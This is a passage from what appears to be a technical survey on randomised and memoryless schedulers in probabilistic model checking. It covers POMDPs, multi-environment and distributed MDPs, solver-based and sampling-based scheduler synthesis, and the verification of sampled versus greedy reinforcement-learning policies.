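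Randomisation can help a memoryless scheduler only if one choice applies to several states and the scheduler may have to make that choice more than once in a run. If the robot in the corridor had enough power for only one move, it would succeed with probability $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12(1-p) = \tfrac12$ for every $p$. In general, if the scheduler makes a choice at most once in a run, the success probability of a mixture is a weighted average of the success probabilities of its actions, so at least one action is as good as the mixture.

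A clock can remove the need for randomisation, because each combination of observation and time occurs at most once in a run. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, some deterministic scheduler is optimal among those that use the latest observation and the time. A complete history also occurs at most once in a run, so deterministic schedulers with unlimited memory can do as well as randomised ones in any POMDP with a single objective.

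### How far coins can replace memory

*Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* gives an example, simplified here, in which randomisation can replace memory almost completely. The system enters one of three states with equal probability, and all three look the same to the controller. "Up" reaches the target from the first state, and "down" reaches it from the second. A wrong move in either state only causes a delay. In the third state, "up" reaches the target but "down" leads to a dead end. The system passes through a state marked yellow immediately before entering the third state, but not before entering the other two.

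| Scheduler | Reaches the target |
|---|---|
| Always "up" (MD) | 2/3 |
| "Up" with probability $p$, where $0<p<1$ (MR) | $2/3 + p/3$ |
| Deterministic with memory | 1 |

The scheduler with memory chooses "up" if it has just observed yellow, and otherwise alternates between the two actions. An MR scheduler can bring the success probability as close to 1 as we like by choosing $p$ close to 1, but it can't reach 1. At $p=1$ the success probability falls to 2/3, because the system never leaves the second state. There is therefore no best MR scheduler, whereas with full observation some MD scheduler always attains the maximum. High values of $p$ also slow the system down. With $p=0.99$ it reaches the target with probability 0.997, but takes 100 steps on average to leave the second state.

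The paper uses this trade-off to learn controllers from people. In its experiments, a user steered a simulated robot through a grid with a moving obstacle and could see only the cells next to the robot. The method counts how often the user chose each action after each observation and turns the counts into the probabilities of an MR scheduler. It doesn't try to reproduce the memory that people rely on for such decisions. PRISM then computes how likely the MR scheduler is to reach the goal without a crash. If the result is too low, the user plays again from the states that contribute most to the failures.

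On a four-by-four grid, three rounds of this raised the success probability from 0.129 to 0.799, and a fourth brought no improvement. A robot that could see the whole grid would succeed with probability 1. We can't tell from the experiment how much of this shortfall comes from the lack of memory, since the user may also have chosen badly.

The method worked on a ten-by-ten grid with about 45,000 states, while a version of PRISM for POMDPs ran out of memory at six by six. However, PRISM was searching for a good scheduler among those with memory, while the new method only had to evaluate the scheduler the user supplied.

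### The cost of finding the best memoryless scheduler

A linear program finds an optimal scheduler in polynomial time when the controller sees the whole state, but deciding whether some MD scheduler meets a bound is NP-complete under partial observation. We can check any proposed scheduler quickly by solving linear equations, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of observations.

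For MR schedulers, Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, prove that the problem is NP-hard and in PSPACE. They also prove that, like the synthesis of MR schedulers for PCTL, it is at least as hard as the *square-root-sum problem*, which asks whether $\sqrt{c_1}+\dots+\sqrt{c_n} \le d$ for given integers $c_1,\ldots,c_n$ and $d$. A computer can calculate the roots to any precision, but the sum may be extremely close to $d$, and at the time nobody had shown that a manageable number of digits is always enough to tell them apart.

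The corridor shows where the square roots come from. Suppose each step that starts in the left cell costs 1 and each step that starts in the right cell costs 2. If the robot moves right with probability $p$, it needs $1/p$ steps on average from the left cell and $1/(1-p)$ from the right cell. Its average total cost is

$$\frac12\left(\frac1p + \frac2{1-p}\right),$$

which is lowest at $p = \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.414$. The minimum is $\tfrac12(1+\sqrt2)^2 \approx 2.91$, compared with 3 for a fair coin.

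With $n$ cells that look alike, each with its own exit action and its own cost $c_i$ per step, the lowest average cost is

$$\frac1n\bigl(\sqrt{c_1}+\dots+\sqrt{c_n}\bigr)^2 .$$

Deciding whether the robot can keep the cost to $d^2/n$ or less therefore means solving the square-root-sum problem. Vlassis and colleagues use a discounted version of this model, in which later costs count for less.

The NP-hardness proof also uses a controller that sees nothing. At each step the controller picks a vertex of a graph, and it receives a penalty of 1 if that vertex is the same as the previous one or next to it. On a ring of four vertices, always picking the same vertex gives a penalty of 1 at every step after the first. Choosing evenly among all four gives an average penalty of 3/4. The best choice is to toss a coin between two opposite vertices, which lowers the average to 1/2.

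In general, the lowest average cost is $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the largest set of vertices with no two adjacent. Finding $k$ is NP-hard. The controller's problem would be trivial without randomisation, because a deterministic memoryless controller that sees nothing can only repeat one action, and a program can try each action in turn.

A later paper, *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, gives the exact complexity when the bound on a reachability probability is "at least" or "at most". It treats a scheduler's unknown action probabilities as parameters of a Markov chain and proves that finding suitable values is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This makes the problem *complete for the existential theory of the reals*, a class between NP and PSPACE. For "more than" and "less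 than", the paper proves only that the problem is NP-hard. A strict inequality that has a solution also has rational solutions nearby, while a non-strict one may hold only at a single irrational point.

The problem is easier, but still NP-complete, if the required probability is 1. As with qualitative PCTL, only the set of actions with positive probability then matters, so a program can guess this set for each observation and check the result. To find out whether the target is reachable with positive probability, it is enough to try the scheduler that gives every action the same probability.

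### Several possible environments

In a POMDP, chance determines what the controller can't see. If an opponent determines it instead, randomisation can help even a controller with unlimited memory. The paper on parametric MDPs illustrates this with a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows our strategy but not the outcomes of our coin tosses. We want to win two rounds in a row before we lose one, and a draw takes us back to the start. If we play deterministically, the opponent can predict and beat every move, so we lose with certainty. If we choose each move with probability 1/3, we lose with probability 0.8.

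In a *multiple-environment MDP*, the opponent makes only one choice, at the beginning. It picks one of several MDPs, called environments, that have the same states and actions. The controller doesn't know which one was picked, so it has to meet the requirement in each. In the corridor, the two starting cells could be two environments. If the robot can make only one move, a deterministic controller succeeds with probability 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, while one that flips a fair coin succeeds with probability 1/2 in both. Meeting the requirement in every environment is the same problem as meeting several requirements at once, one for each environment.

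*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a deck with one of its 52 cards missing. The player has to name the missing card, but may first look at the top card and reshuffle as often as desired. A player who waits until 51 different cards have appeared succeeds with probability 1 and needs memory but no randomisation. If the player had to guess without looking, any fixed guess would be wrong in 51 of the 52 environments, while a uniformly random guess would succeed with probability 1/52 in each.

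In a second version, the deck has an extra copy of one card. The player can draw many times and then name the card that appeared most often. More draws bring the success probability closer to 1, but it never reaches 1, because another card could always come up more often by chance. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deterministic schedulers are enough for success with probability 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. For lower thresholds, randomisation may be necessary.

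Kuhn's theorem explains the difference. It shows that a randomised scheduler is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic ones before the run. If the randomised scheduler fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each of $n$ environments, its failure probabilities add up to at most $n\varepsilon$. This total is an average over the deterministic schedulers, so at least one of them has a total of at most $n\varepsilon$, and therefore fails with at most that probability in every environment. If $\varepsilon$ is 0 or can be made arbitrarily small, we lose nothing by using a deterministic scheduler. But with two environments and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, as in the one-move corridor, the bound is 1, so the argument guarantees nothing.

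These problems are easier to solve than the corresponding ones for POMDPs. Deciding whether a scheduler can come arbitrarily close to success with probability 1 in all environments is PSPACE-complete, and takes polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed. Chatterjee and colleagues also give an algorithm that approximates the best probability a scheduler can guarantee, although it may need doubly exponential memory. For POMDPs, no algorithm can solve either problem in general.

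Bovy and colleagues combine several environments with partial observation and a fixed number of steps. They ask whether a controller can guarantee a given expected reward:

| What the controller can use | One environment | Several environments |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state and the full history | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Partial observations and the full history | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
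| Only its own past actions | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Only the latest observation and the time | NP-complete | complete for the existential theory of the reals |

With several environments, as in the last row, a controller may need to randomise even if it has a clock. Without memory, it also can't coordinate its random choices at different times. Suppose it acts twice without seeing anything, and there are two environments. In one it succeeds only if it takes $a$ both times, and in the other only if it takes $b$ both times. A controller that tosses one coin and remembers the result succeeds with probability 1/2 in each. A controller without memory takes $a$ with probability $p$ the first time and $q$ the second, so its success probabilities are $pq$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$. Their product is at most 1/16, so the lower of the two is at most 1/4.

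More memory can make a good controller easier to find. With $n$ environments, an optimal controller only has to choose at random among $n$ deterministic plans before it starts. If it receives no observations and has at least $n$ memory modes, it can store its choice, and the search for a controller is only NP-complete. If it is guaranteed only $0.9n$ modes, or any other fixed fraction of $n$ below 1, the problem becomes complete for the existential theory of the reals. A controller that does receive observations may need its memory for them, and Bovy and colleagues prove that having $n$ modes then no longer makes the problem easier.

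### Components that see only their own state

In a distributed system, several components make choices, and each sees only part of the state. Giro and D'Argenio, in *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, give an example in which one player tosses a coin and hides it, and another guesses the result. The guess should be right with probability 1/2. A standard model checker computes a maximum probability of 1, because it allows a scheduler whose choice of guess depends on the hidden result.

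A *distributed scheduler* combines a separate local scheduler for each component, which sees only what that component can see. A standard model checker also considers schedulers that break this restriction, and *Distributed probabilistic input/output automata* (Giro, D'Argenio and Ferrer Fioriti, 2014) describes the resulting probabilities as over-estimations. If the model checker confirms that an error has probability at most 0.01 under every scheduler, the same bound holds for every distributed scheduler. But if it finds a violation, the scheduler responsible may depend on information that no component has. In synthesis, the model checker may likewise propose a controller that nobody can build.

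No algorithm can compute the true maximum in general. Giro and D'Argenio prove this with a system of two components. One changes its state at random in response to letters, and the other chooses the letters without seeing that state. For such systems, it is undecidable whether some sequence of letters reaches a target with probability above 0.99 or every sequence reaches it with probability at most 0.01, even if we know that one of the two is true. An algorithm therefore can't approximate the maximum to within any fixed error below 1/2. An error of 1/2 is trivial to achieve by always answering 1/2. Since only one component makes choices, the system is a POMDP, so the result also applies to POMDPs with unlimited memory.

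Giro and D'Argenio prove that deterministic distributed schedulers can come as close to the maximum probability of success as randomised ones. They first limit the run to $N$ steps and consider one component and one history of what it has seen. This history occurs at most once in a run, so the probability of success is an average over the actions the component might take next, and they replace the random choice with the best action. After finitely many replacements, the scheduler is deterministic for the first $N$ steps. Making $N$ large enough brings the probability of success within $N$ steps as close as they like to the probability without a step limit.

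In this proof, each component remembers its own history. *On the Expressive Power of Schedulers in Distributed Probabilistic Systems* (Giro and D'Argenio, 2009) extends the result from reachability to all events that have a well-defined probability. It also shows that this memory can be essential, because memoryless distributed schedulers may fall short of the maximum probability.

The order in which the components run can also reveal hidden information. In *Model Checking Concurrent Programs with Nondeterminism and Randomization*, Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan (2010) let a global scheduler with full information decide which process runs next, while each process makes its own choices from what it can observe. Under their definition, a process also observes the steps in which other processes run. Suppose we add to the coin game a third process that is always ready to run. The global scheduler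 can let the guesser act immediately after heads, and let the third process run first after tails. The guesser can then work out the result by counting steps, so the maximum is 1 again.

Chadha and colleagues prove that verification under these schedulers is also undecidable in general, but they find some decidable cases. For example, checking that a program satisfies a safety requirement with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete, which is no harder than for schedulers with full information. Any violation of such a requirement occurs after finitely many steps, and it matters only whether some scheduler makes a violation possible, however unlikely.

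Giro and D'Argenio (2009) restrict how a scheduler may choose the order of the components, and call the remaining schedulers *strongly distributed*. Under this restriction, deterministic schedulers are no longer enough to find the worst case, which can require both memory and randomisation. A tool that checked only deterministic strongly distributed schedulers could therefore underestimate the probability of an error.

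## How can a tool search the infinitely many randomised schedulers?

A model with 20 states and three actions in each has $3^{20}$ MD schedulers, about 3.5 billion. A program that tests a million of them per second needs about an hour to test them all. With 40 states, it would need about 385,000 years.

MR schedulers form a continuum. With three actions per state, two probabilities can vary freely and determine the third, so an MR scheduler for 20 states is a point in a 40-dimensional space. A program that tried only multiples of 0.1 would still have to check about $2.5\cdot10^{36}$ schedulers. It would also miss 5/13, the value that gives a probability of exactly 0.8 of reaching the target in Kwiatkowska's example. A tool therefore has to reason about whole sets of schedulers at once.

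### Leaving the search to a solver

One approach uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. Given a list of conditions with unknowns, this program tries to find values that meet them all or to prove that none exist.

For MD schedulers, Ábrahám and colleagues give each state $s$ a variable $\sigma_s$ whose value is one of the available actions. In the two-action example, suppose we want to reach $t_1$ with probability 0.5. Writing $x_s$ for the probability of reaching $t_1$ from $s$, the conditions are

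$$\sigma_{s_0}=\alpha \;\vee\; \sigma_{s_0}=\beta, \qquad x_{t_1}=1, \qquad x_{t_2}=0, \qquad x_{s_0}=0.5,$$

$$\sigma_{s_0}=\alpha \Rightarrow x_{s_0}=x_{t_1}, \qquad \sigma_{s_0}=\beta \Rightarrow x_{s_0}=x_{t_2}.$$

The solver tries $\alpha$ and gets $x_{s_0}=1$, then tries $\beta$ and gets 0. Both contradict the requirement, so no MD scheduler works.

For MR schedulers, Gerlach and colleagues replaced the discrete choice in 2023 with a real number for each action. The conditions on $\sigma_{s_0}$ become

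$$0\le p_\alpha,p_\beta\le 1, \qquad p_\alpha+p_\beta=1, \qquad x_{s_0}=p_\alpha\, x_{t_1}+p_\beta\, x_{t_2},$$

and the solver finds $p_\alpha=p_\beta=0.5$.

Kwiatkowska's example shows why the change makes the solver's work harder. In the MD version, choosing $a$ gives $x_0=x_1$ and choosing $b$ gives $x_0=0.25\,x_0+0.5$. Once the solver has fixed the choice, only linear equations remain. The MR version has the single equation

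$$x_0 = p_a\,x_1 + p_b\,(0.25\,x_0+0.5),$$

which multiplies unknown action probabilities by unknown reachability probabilities. Algorithms for such nonlinear conditions exist, but according to the 2023 paper, all available tools take doubly exponential time in the number of variables.

Both encodings need a further condition to rule out false solutions. In the stay-or-go example, always staying gives the equation $x_{s_0}=x_{s_0}$, which 0.5 satisfies even though the system never reaches the target. Ábrahám and colleagues therefore give each state a number $d_s$. If $x_s$ is positive, $s$ must have a successor that is in the target or has a smaller number. If the scheduler always stays, the only successor of $s_0$ is $s_0$, and $d_{s_0}$ can't be smaller than itself, so $x_{s_0}$ must be 0. With this condition, the solver correctly reports that no MR scheduler gives 0.5, though some general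 schedulers, which it doesn't search, do.

When a specification compares several runs, the encodings track the runs together, so two runs of a model with 35 states need variables for each of the $35^2=1225$ pairs of states. In the MR version, each term of the equations for two runs contains two unknown action probabilities and an unknown value.

The 2020 method could handle small models. It took 0.9 seconds to check the two-thread program for the secrets 0 and 1 (seven states) and 28 minutes for the secrets 0 and 15 (35 states). It took almost 17 hours to find a die procedure that uses only a fair coin, on a model with 20 states and 404 transitions. Finding an MD scheduler is NP-complete in the number of states, so some growth of this kind is hard to avoid.

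### Sharing probabilities between states

The 2023 method searches only the MR schedulers that use the same probabilities in all states with the same available actions. Its variables are $\sigma_{A,\alpha}$, the probability of taking $\alpha$ in any state whose set of available actions is $A$. This restriction suits the two-thread program because the scheduler's choices then can't depend on the secret.

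In the model with 20 states and the same three actions in each, the restriction leaves two free probabilities instead of 40, and only three of the 3.5 billion deterministic schedulers, one for each action. The restricted class therefore includes some randomised schedulers that the 2020 method leaves out, but excludes nearly all the MD schedulers that the 2020 method covers. A claim about all schedulers can pass the 2023 check and still fail for an MD scheduler outside this class.

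For example, the robot from the previous section had to take $a$ in one state and $b$ in the next. If both states offer only these two actions, the restriction limits its success probability to 1/4, just as when the robot couldn't tell the states apart. The claim "every scheduler succeeds with probability at most 1/4" therefore passes, although an MD scheduler that can tell the states apart succeeds with probability 1.

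The restriction in effect turns the MDP into a partially observable MDP (POMDP) in which the scheduler sees only which actions are available. Conversely, we can express any memoryless scheduling problem for a POMDP in this form by giving the actions different names for each observation. Checking a single reachability bound for the restricted class is therefore as hard as for memoryless schedulers in a POMDP.

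The result also depends on how the modeller names the actions. If every state uses its own names, no two states have the same set $A$, and the restriction has no effect. In the two-thread program, that would again allow schedulers that read the secret.

The experiments, which also searched for suitable delays, soon reached their limits:

| Example | States | Variables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
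| Two threads, secrets 0 and 1 | 7 | 829 | solved in 16 seconds |
| Two threads, secrets 0 and 2 | 9 | 1,287 | no answer after an hour |
| RSA timing, one key bit | 15 | 3,265 | no answer after an hour |
| Order of printed letters | 24 | 14,716 | out of memory |

In the last two cases, the solver failed even on a simplified formula. Gerlach and colleagues conclude that their implementation "does not scale beyond a few states". They attribute the nonlinear conditions to the randomised schedulers alone, although the delays add variables.

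For a fixed number of runs, the size of the encoding is polynomial in the number of states, so the method takes doubly exponential time in the number of states. This is far too slow for large models. The paper also states that the encoding has polynomial size, but contradicts this by estimating triply exponential time, on the grounds that the number of variables grows exponentially with the number of states.

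### Action probabilities as parameters

A *parametric Markov chain* is a Markov chain in which some transition probabilities are expressions with unknowns, such as $p$ and $1-p$. An MDP becomes a parametric Markov chain if we treat the action probabilities of an MR scheduler as unknowns. Each choice of values for these unknowns gives the Markov chain that one MR scheduler induces.

State elimination, as in the second section, then gives a formula for the reachability probability in terms of the unknowns. For Kwiatkowska's example, the formula was $(0.5+0.3p)/(0.75+0.05p)$.

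With many choices, the formula can become enormous. Assume that every scheduler eventually reaches an absorbing state, and let $Q_\delta$ contain the probabilities of moving between non-absorbing states under an MD scheduler $\delta$. Each row of the matrix $I-Q_\sigma$ for an MR scheduler $\sigma$ is an average of the rows for the available actions. Expanding the determinants in Cramer's rule row by row gives

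$$x_\sigma = \frac{\sum_{\delta} w_\delta\, D_\delta\, x_\delta}{\sum_{\delta} w_\delta\, D_\delta}, \qquad w_\delta = \prod_s \sigma(s,\delta(s)), \qquad D_\delta=\det(I-Q_\delta) > 0.$$

The sums run over all MD schedulers, and $x_\delta$ is the probability of reaching the target under $\delta$. In Kwiatkowska's example, $D_a = 0.4$ and $D_b = 0.375$, and substituting these values gives the formula above.

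The value of any MR scheduler is therefore a weighted average of the values of the MD schedulers. But the full average can have one term for each MD scheduler, or 3.5 billion terms in the model with 20 states.

If states share a parameter, the extremes can lie strictly between the end points. In the example where the system has to take $a$ and then $b$, only the MD scheduler "$a$, then $b$" succeeds. The shared class excludes this scheduler, but its weight in the average is still $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=\tfrac12$.

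*Interval Markov chains* are closely related models that give a range for each transition probability, such as 0.59 to 0.61. Gerlach and colleagues (2026) describe how to turn one into an MDP. Each state gets one action for every extreme distribution that the ranges allow, and a scheduler can mix these actions to produce any other allowed distribution.

Whether the scheduler needs memory depends on what the ranges mean. If each probability has a fixed but unknown value, finding suitable values means finding an MR scheduler. If the probabilities may change at each visit to a state, it means finding a general scheduler. The translation can greatly enlarge the model. A state with 20 successors, each with a probability between 0 and 0.1, has 184,756 extreme distributions, because any ten successors can have probability 0.1 while the rest have 0.

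### Drawing schedulers at random

When a model is too large to store, *statistical model checking* can simulate many runs and count how many satisfy the property. To estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, a standard bound requires 26,492 runs, whatever the size of the model. In an MDP, all these runs have to follow the same scheduler, but a table of its choices may be as large as the model.

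*Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2013) represents a scheduler by a single integer. At every step, the simulator combines this integer with the history so far, hashes the result into a seed, or starting value, for a pseudo-random number generator, and uses the generator's first number to pick an action. The generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed, so the same scheduler always makes the same choice after the same history. For a memoryless scheduler, the simulator uses only the current state instead of the history. A separate generator with a fresh seed for each run determines the chance events.

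Giving the choices their own random number generator with a fixed seed would not work, because the tenth choice, for example, would be the same in every run, regardless of the system's state or history.

The simulator doesn't have to store the history either. If $v_i$ is the next piece of the state description and has $b_i$ bits, it updates the hash code by

$$h_i = (h_{i-1}\cdot 2^{b_i} + v_i) \bmod m,$$

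where $h_0$ is the scheduler's integer and $m$ is a large prime. All it has to remember is the previous code.

This method cannot draw a scheduler that randomises its choices. D'Argenio and colleagues, who build on it in their work on smart sampling, stress that the generator resolves the choices without making them probabilistic. Deterministic schedulers are enough for a maximum or minimum probability, but in the earlier dispatcher example, no sampled scheduler can make the two servers equally likely. A tool could get around this with a convex combination of two sampled schedulers, one with a value below the required value and the other with a value above it.

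The method also misses many deterministic schedulers, because there are only $m$ hash codes. For example, suppose $m=7$, the states are 0 and 1, with one bit each, and the scheduler number is 3. The history "0" gets the code $(3\cdot2+0) \bmod 7=6$, and the history "0, 1" gets $(6\cdot2+1) \bmod 7=6$. If both states offer the same actions, this scheduler has to choose the same action after both histories.

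Two scheduler numbers with the same remainder modulo $m$ give the same scheduler, so the numbers can give at most $m$ different schedulers. The paper's arithmetic requires $m$ to be at most half the largest integer the computer can handle directly, so the limit on a 64-bit computer is about $9.2\cdot10^{18}$. A model with 40 states and three actions in each has about $1.2\cdot10^{19}$ MD schedulers, so with a fixed $m$ some of them can never occur.

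Testing many schedulers also makes it more likely that some estimates will be too high or too low by chance. Legay and colleagues compensate by limiting the error probability of each test to $1-\sqrt[M]{1-\alpha}$, which gives an overall error probability of $\alpha$ across $M$ schedulers. With 1,000 schedulers and the accuracy above, this raises the number of runs per scheduler from 26,492 to about 61,000.

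Smart sampling reduces the number of simulation runs needed. It uses a small share of the runs to make rough estimates for many schedulers, discards the worst schedulers, and uses the remaining runs to examine the others more closely. D'Argenio and colleagues state that this can reduce the number of runs by a factor of more than $N/(2+\log_2 N)$, where $N$ is the number of runs needed for one estimate. For $N=26{,}492$, the factor is over 1,500.

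Sampling works better when a larger share of the schedulers is nearly optimal. If half of them are, finding one takes two draws on average. If there are 20 states with three actions each, and only one action is right in each state, a nearly optimal scheduler turns up on average once in about 3.5 billion draws.

Legay and colleagues also describe an earlier statistical algorithm that uses randomised schedulers, but only as an intermediate step. It starts with a randomised memoryless scheduler, simulates it, and shifts probability towards the actions that occurred in successful runs. They point out that this may not find the best scheduler, so the algorithm has to restart repeatedly.

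### Computing only the two extremes

The 2026 algorithm by Gerlach and colleagues avoids this search when checking relational properties, which compare weighted sums of probabilities. It allows general schedulers, whose values fill the interval between the minimum and the maximum, so it needs only these two numbers.

The errand-running robot from an earlier section illustrates the steps. An errand takes it to $A$, from which it returns to the start with probability 0.8 and otherwise breaks down. Going home takes it to $B$, where it stays. Suppose we ask whether some scheduler makes the probabilities of visiting $A$ and $B$ add up to exactly 1.5.

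The algorithm first *unfolds* the model by adding to each state a record of the targets already visited. The start now has two copies, one for before the first visit to $A$ and one for after. The algorithm then assigns a reward of 1 to the first visit to each target, so the expected total reward equals the sum of the two probabilities. If the property had weights, they would replace the 1s, and some rewards could be negative.

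It then computes the highest and lowest expected reward. After an errand, the robot can earn 1 more by going home, or nothing more by running errands until it breaks down. The maximum from the start is therefore $1+0.8\cdot1=1.8$, and the minimum is 1. Because 1.5 lies between them, the answer is yes.

The algorithm also yields a scheduler. With probability $(1.5-1)/(1.8-1)=0.625$, the robot runs one errand and then goes home, and otherwise it goes straight home. It visits $A$ with probability 0.625 and $B$ with probability 0.875, which sum to 1.5. No MR scheduler can do this, since the best one reaches a sum of only about 1.38. The algorithm calculates the probability 0.625 directly, without searching for it.

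If a property involves several starting states or schedulers, the algorithm handles each combination separately and adds up the results. This is valid even when two runs share a scheduler, because a general scheduler's choices can depend on where the run started.

For properties about visiting sets infinitely often, the algorithm first replaces each maximal end component with a single state. From there, the scheduler can leave the component or stay for ever. If it stays, it moves to a final state, and there is one for each combination of sets it can keep visiting. This turns the original question into one about reaching the final states.

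Exact computation is slow, so the implementation approximates the two extremes and tracks the possible error. If the required value is too close to either extreme, the implementation may be unable to give a definite answer.

### Why the larger class is easier to check

Deciding whether a scheduler can reach two targets with equal probability takes polynomial time for general schedulers but is strongly NP-complete for memoryless deterministic (MD) schedulers. Under general schedulers, the achievable differences between the two probabilities form an interval, so the algorithm only has to find its two ends and check whether it contains zero. MD schedulers may achieve only some of the values between their extremes, and there may be exponentially many such schedulers to consider.

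"Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all the numbers in the input are small. The subset-sum problem from an earlier section is not hard in this sense, because a simple table solves it quickly when the numbers are small. The earlier reduction from graph paths uses only transition probabilities such as 1/2, so the difficulty comes from the structure of the model.

With a positive tolerance, Gerlach and colleagues prove only ordinary NP-hardness. Their construction requires a tolerance small enough to distinguish values such as $2^{-(n-1)}$ and $2^{-(n-2)}$, so its denominator must be large.

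The number of targets can still make the problem hard for general schedulers. With $m$ targets, the unfolding can make up to $2^m$ copies of the model. Some growth of this kind seems unavoidable, because the probabilities of visiting $m$ targets add up to $m$ only if all of them are visited with probability 1, and deciding whether a scheduler can achieve this is PSPACE-complete. The algorithm takes polynomial time if the number of different target sets is fixed, if the system can't leave any target, or if each probability has its own scheduler.

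In these cases, several comparisons joined by "and" remain easy as long as they require sums to be equal, approximately equal, larger or smaller. The algorithm adds them to the linear program over visit counts described in the section on several requirements.

Requiring values to *differ* by more than some $\varepsilon>0$ can make the problem strongly NP-complete, even for general schedulers. In the two-action example, suppose each variable of a logical formula has its own scheduler, whose probability of reaching $t_1$ must differ from 0.5 by more than 0.4. This probability is then either below 0.1, which represents false, or above 0.9, which represents true. The clause "$u$ or $v$ or $w$" becomes the condition that the three probabilities add up to at least 0.5. Suitable schedulers therefore exist exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

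Merely requiring values to be *unequal* doesn't have this effect. If each such condition can be met on its own together with the other comparisons, almost any mixture of the solutions meets them all. Checking this takes one linear program for the other comparisons and a few more for each "unequal" condition. The overview table in the 2026 paper reverses the two results, assigning the hard one to equality and the easy one to differences, but the paper's theorem and proof assign them correctly.

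### Running times

Gerlach and colleagues compared their tool with two others that check only MD schedulers. HyperProb uses an SMT solver in the same way as the 2020 method. HyperPAYNT uses abstraction refinement, which examines groups of schedulers together and splits a group only when necessary. The experiments ran on a single laptop core with 16 GB of memory and a limit of one hour. In the table, "no result" means that a tool ran out of time or memory:

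| Benchmark | States | 2026 tool | HyperPAYNT | HyperProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's method, 20 bits | 383 | under 1 s | under 1 s | no result |
| Von Neumann's method, 200 bits | 39,803 | about 10 s | no result | no result |
| Robot and janitor, 100 × 100 grid | 994,803 | 7 s | no result | not supported |
| RSA timing, two schedulers | 13,039 | under 1 s | 115 s | not supported |
| RSA timing, two schedulers | 307,175 | 23 s | no result | not supported |
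| Two threads, secrets 20 and 5,000 | 60,012 | under 1 s | 1,076 s | no result |

In the first five rows, MD and general schedulers give the same verdict, so the tools solve equivalent problems. In the last row, the verdicts could differ, although both searches found a violation.

On one benchmark with only 25 states, HyperPAYNT took 41 minutes and the 2026 tool took less than a second. The tools gave different verdicts because the claim was true for MD schedulers but false for general ones.

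The new tool's running time depends on more than the model's size. The tool checked a robot model with almost eight million states in 53 seconds, but took about 29 minutes on the model of von Neumann's method with 400 bits, which has only 160,000 states. The von Neumann model contains many loops, which slow down value iteration. For the RSA benchmarks, building the model took nearly all the time, and the check took less than a second.

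The tool also handled the token-ring protocol with 20 processes and about a million states in just over nine minutes. HyperProb solved the protocol with three processes but not with ten. The implementation doesn't yet support several comparisons under one scheduler, and requirements that follow two runs step by step are outside its scope. Both still need the slower methods.

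## What goes wrong when a randomised learned policy is verified as if it were deterministic?

The tools in the previous section searched for a scheduler. If a program has already learned how to act, we have the scheduler and only need to check it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more. The policy is often a neural network that reads the current state and gives each action a score. Many methods turn the scores $z_1,\ldots,z_n$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

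$$\pi(a_j \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_n}},$$

and then draw the next action at random. Two actions with scores of 4.6 and 0, for example, get probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.01. If the network sees the whole state and keeps no memory, such a policy is an MR scheduler.

Bacci and Parker (2022) explain in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this randomness lets the program explore during training, helps when part of the state is hidden, and makes it easier to balance several objectives. But engineers often don't want it in the finished controller. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* that it is common to train a randomised policy and deploy only its deterministic version.

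A network that outputs action probabilities can be run as a *sampled* policy, which draws each action from those probabilities, or as a *greedy* policy, which always takes the most likely action. These are different schedulers, and one can be safe when the other is not.

### Three checks

| Check | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled policy | the Markov chain induced by the network's probabilities | exact if the controller samples |
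| Greedy policy | the Markov chain that follows only the likeliest action | exact if the controller is greedy |
| All schedulers | the whole MDP | the minimum and maximum for any controller |

The last check covers both ways of acting, but it uses nothing the policy has learned. A self-driving car always has some sequence of actions that ends in a crash, so the maximum crash probability may be 1 even when the policy is excellent.

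The greedy check need not cover the sampled policy, even though MD schedulers are enough for a bound on one probability. The theorem guarantees only that *some* MD scheduler fails at least as often as the randomised policy, and that scheduler may not be the greedy one. The proof obtains the highest failure probability by replacing each random choice with the most dangerous action, which may be one that the policy rarely takes.

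### How far apart the results can be

Suppose a machine has one working state. At each step, the policy chooses a safe action with probability 0.99 and a fatal one with probability 0.01. The greedy policy always chooses the safe action, so it never fails. The sampled policy behaves like the MR scheduler in the stay-or-go example that leaves with probability 0.01 at each step. It fails within 100 steps with probability $1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, and it eventually fails with probability 1 if there is no step limit.

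The difference can also be in the opposite direction. Suppose a robot moves between two cells, each with an exit. In either cell, the policy moves to the other cell with probability 0.6 and takes the exit with probability 0.4. A robot that always takes the more probable action moves back and forth forever, whereas one that samples its actions from the policy exits with probability 1, after 2.5 steps on average.

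We can limit the gap if the policy is nearly deterministic. Suppose the likeliest action has a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ in every state. A sampled policy then takes the likeliest action $k$ times in a row with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, and in that case it behaves exactly like the greedy one. For any event within $k$ steps, the two probabilities therefore differ by at most

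$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k .$$

Over 100 steps, this bound is about 0.001 for $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and 0.63 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The machine with the fatal action shows that the gap can be that large.

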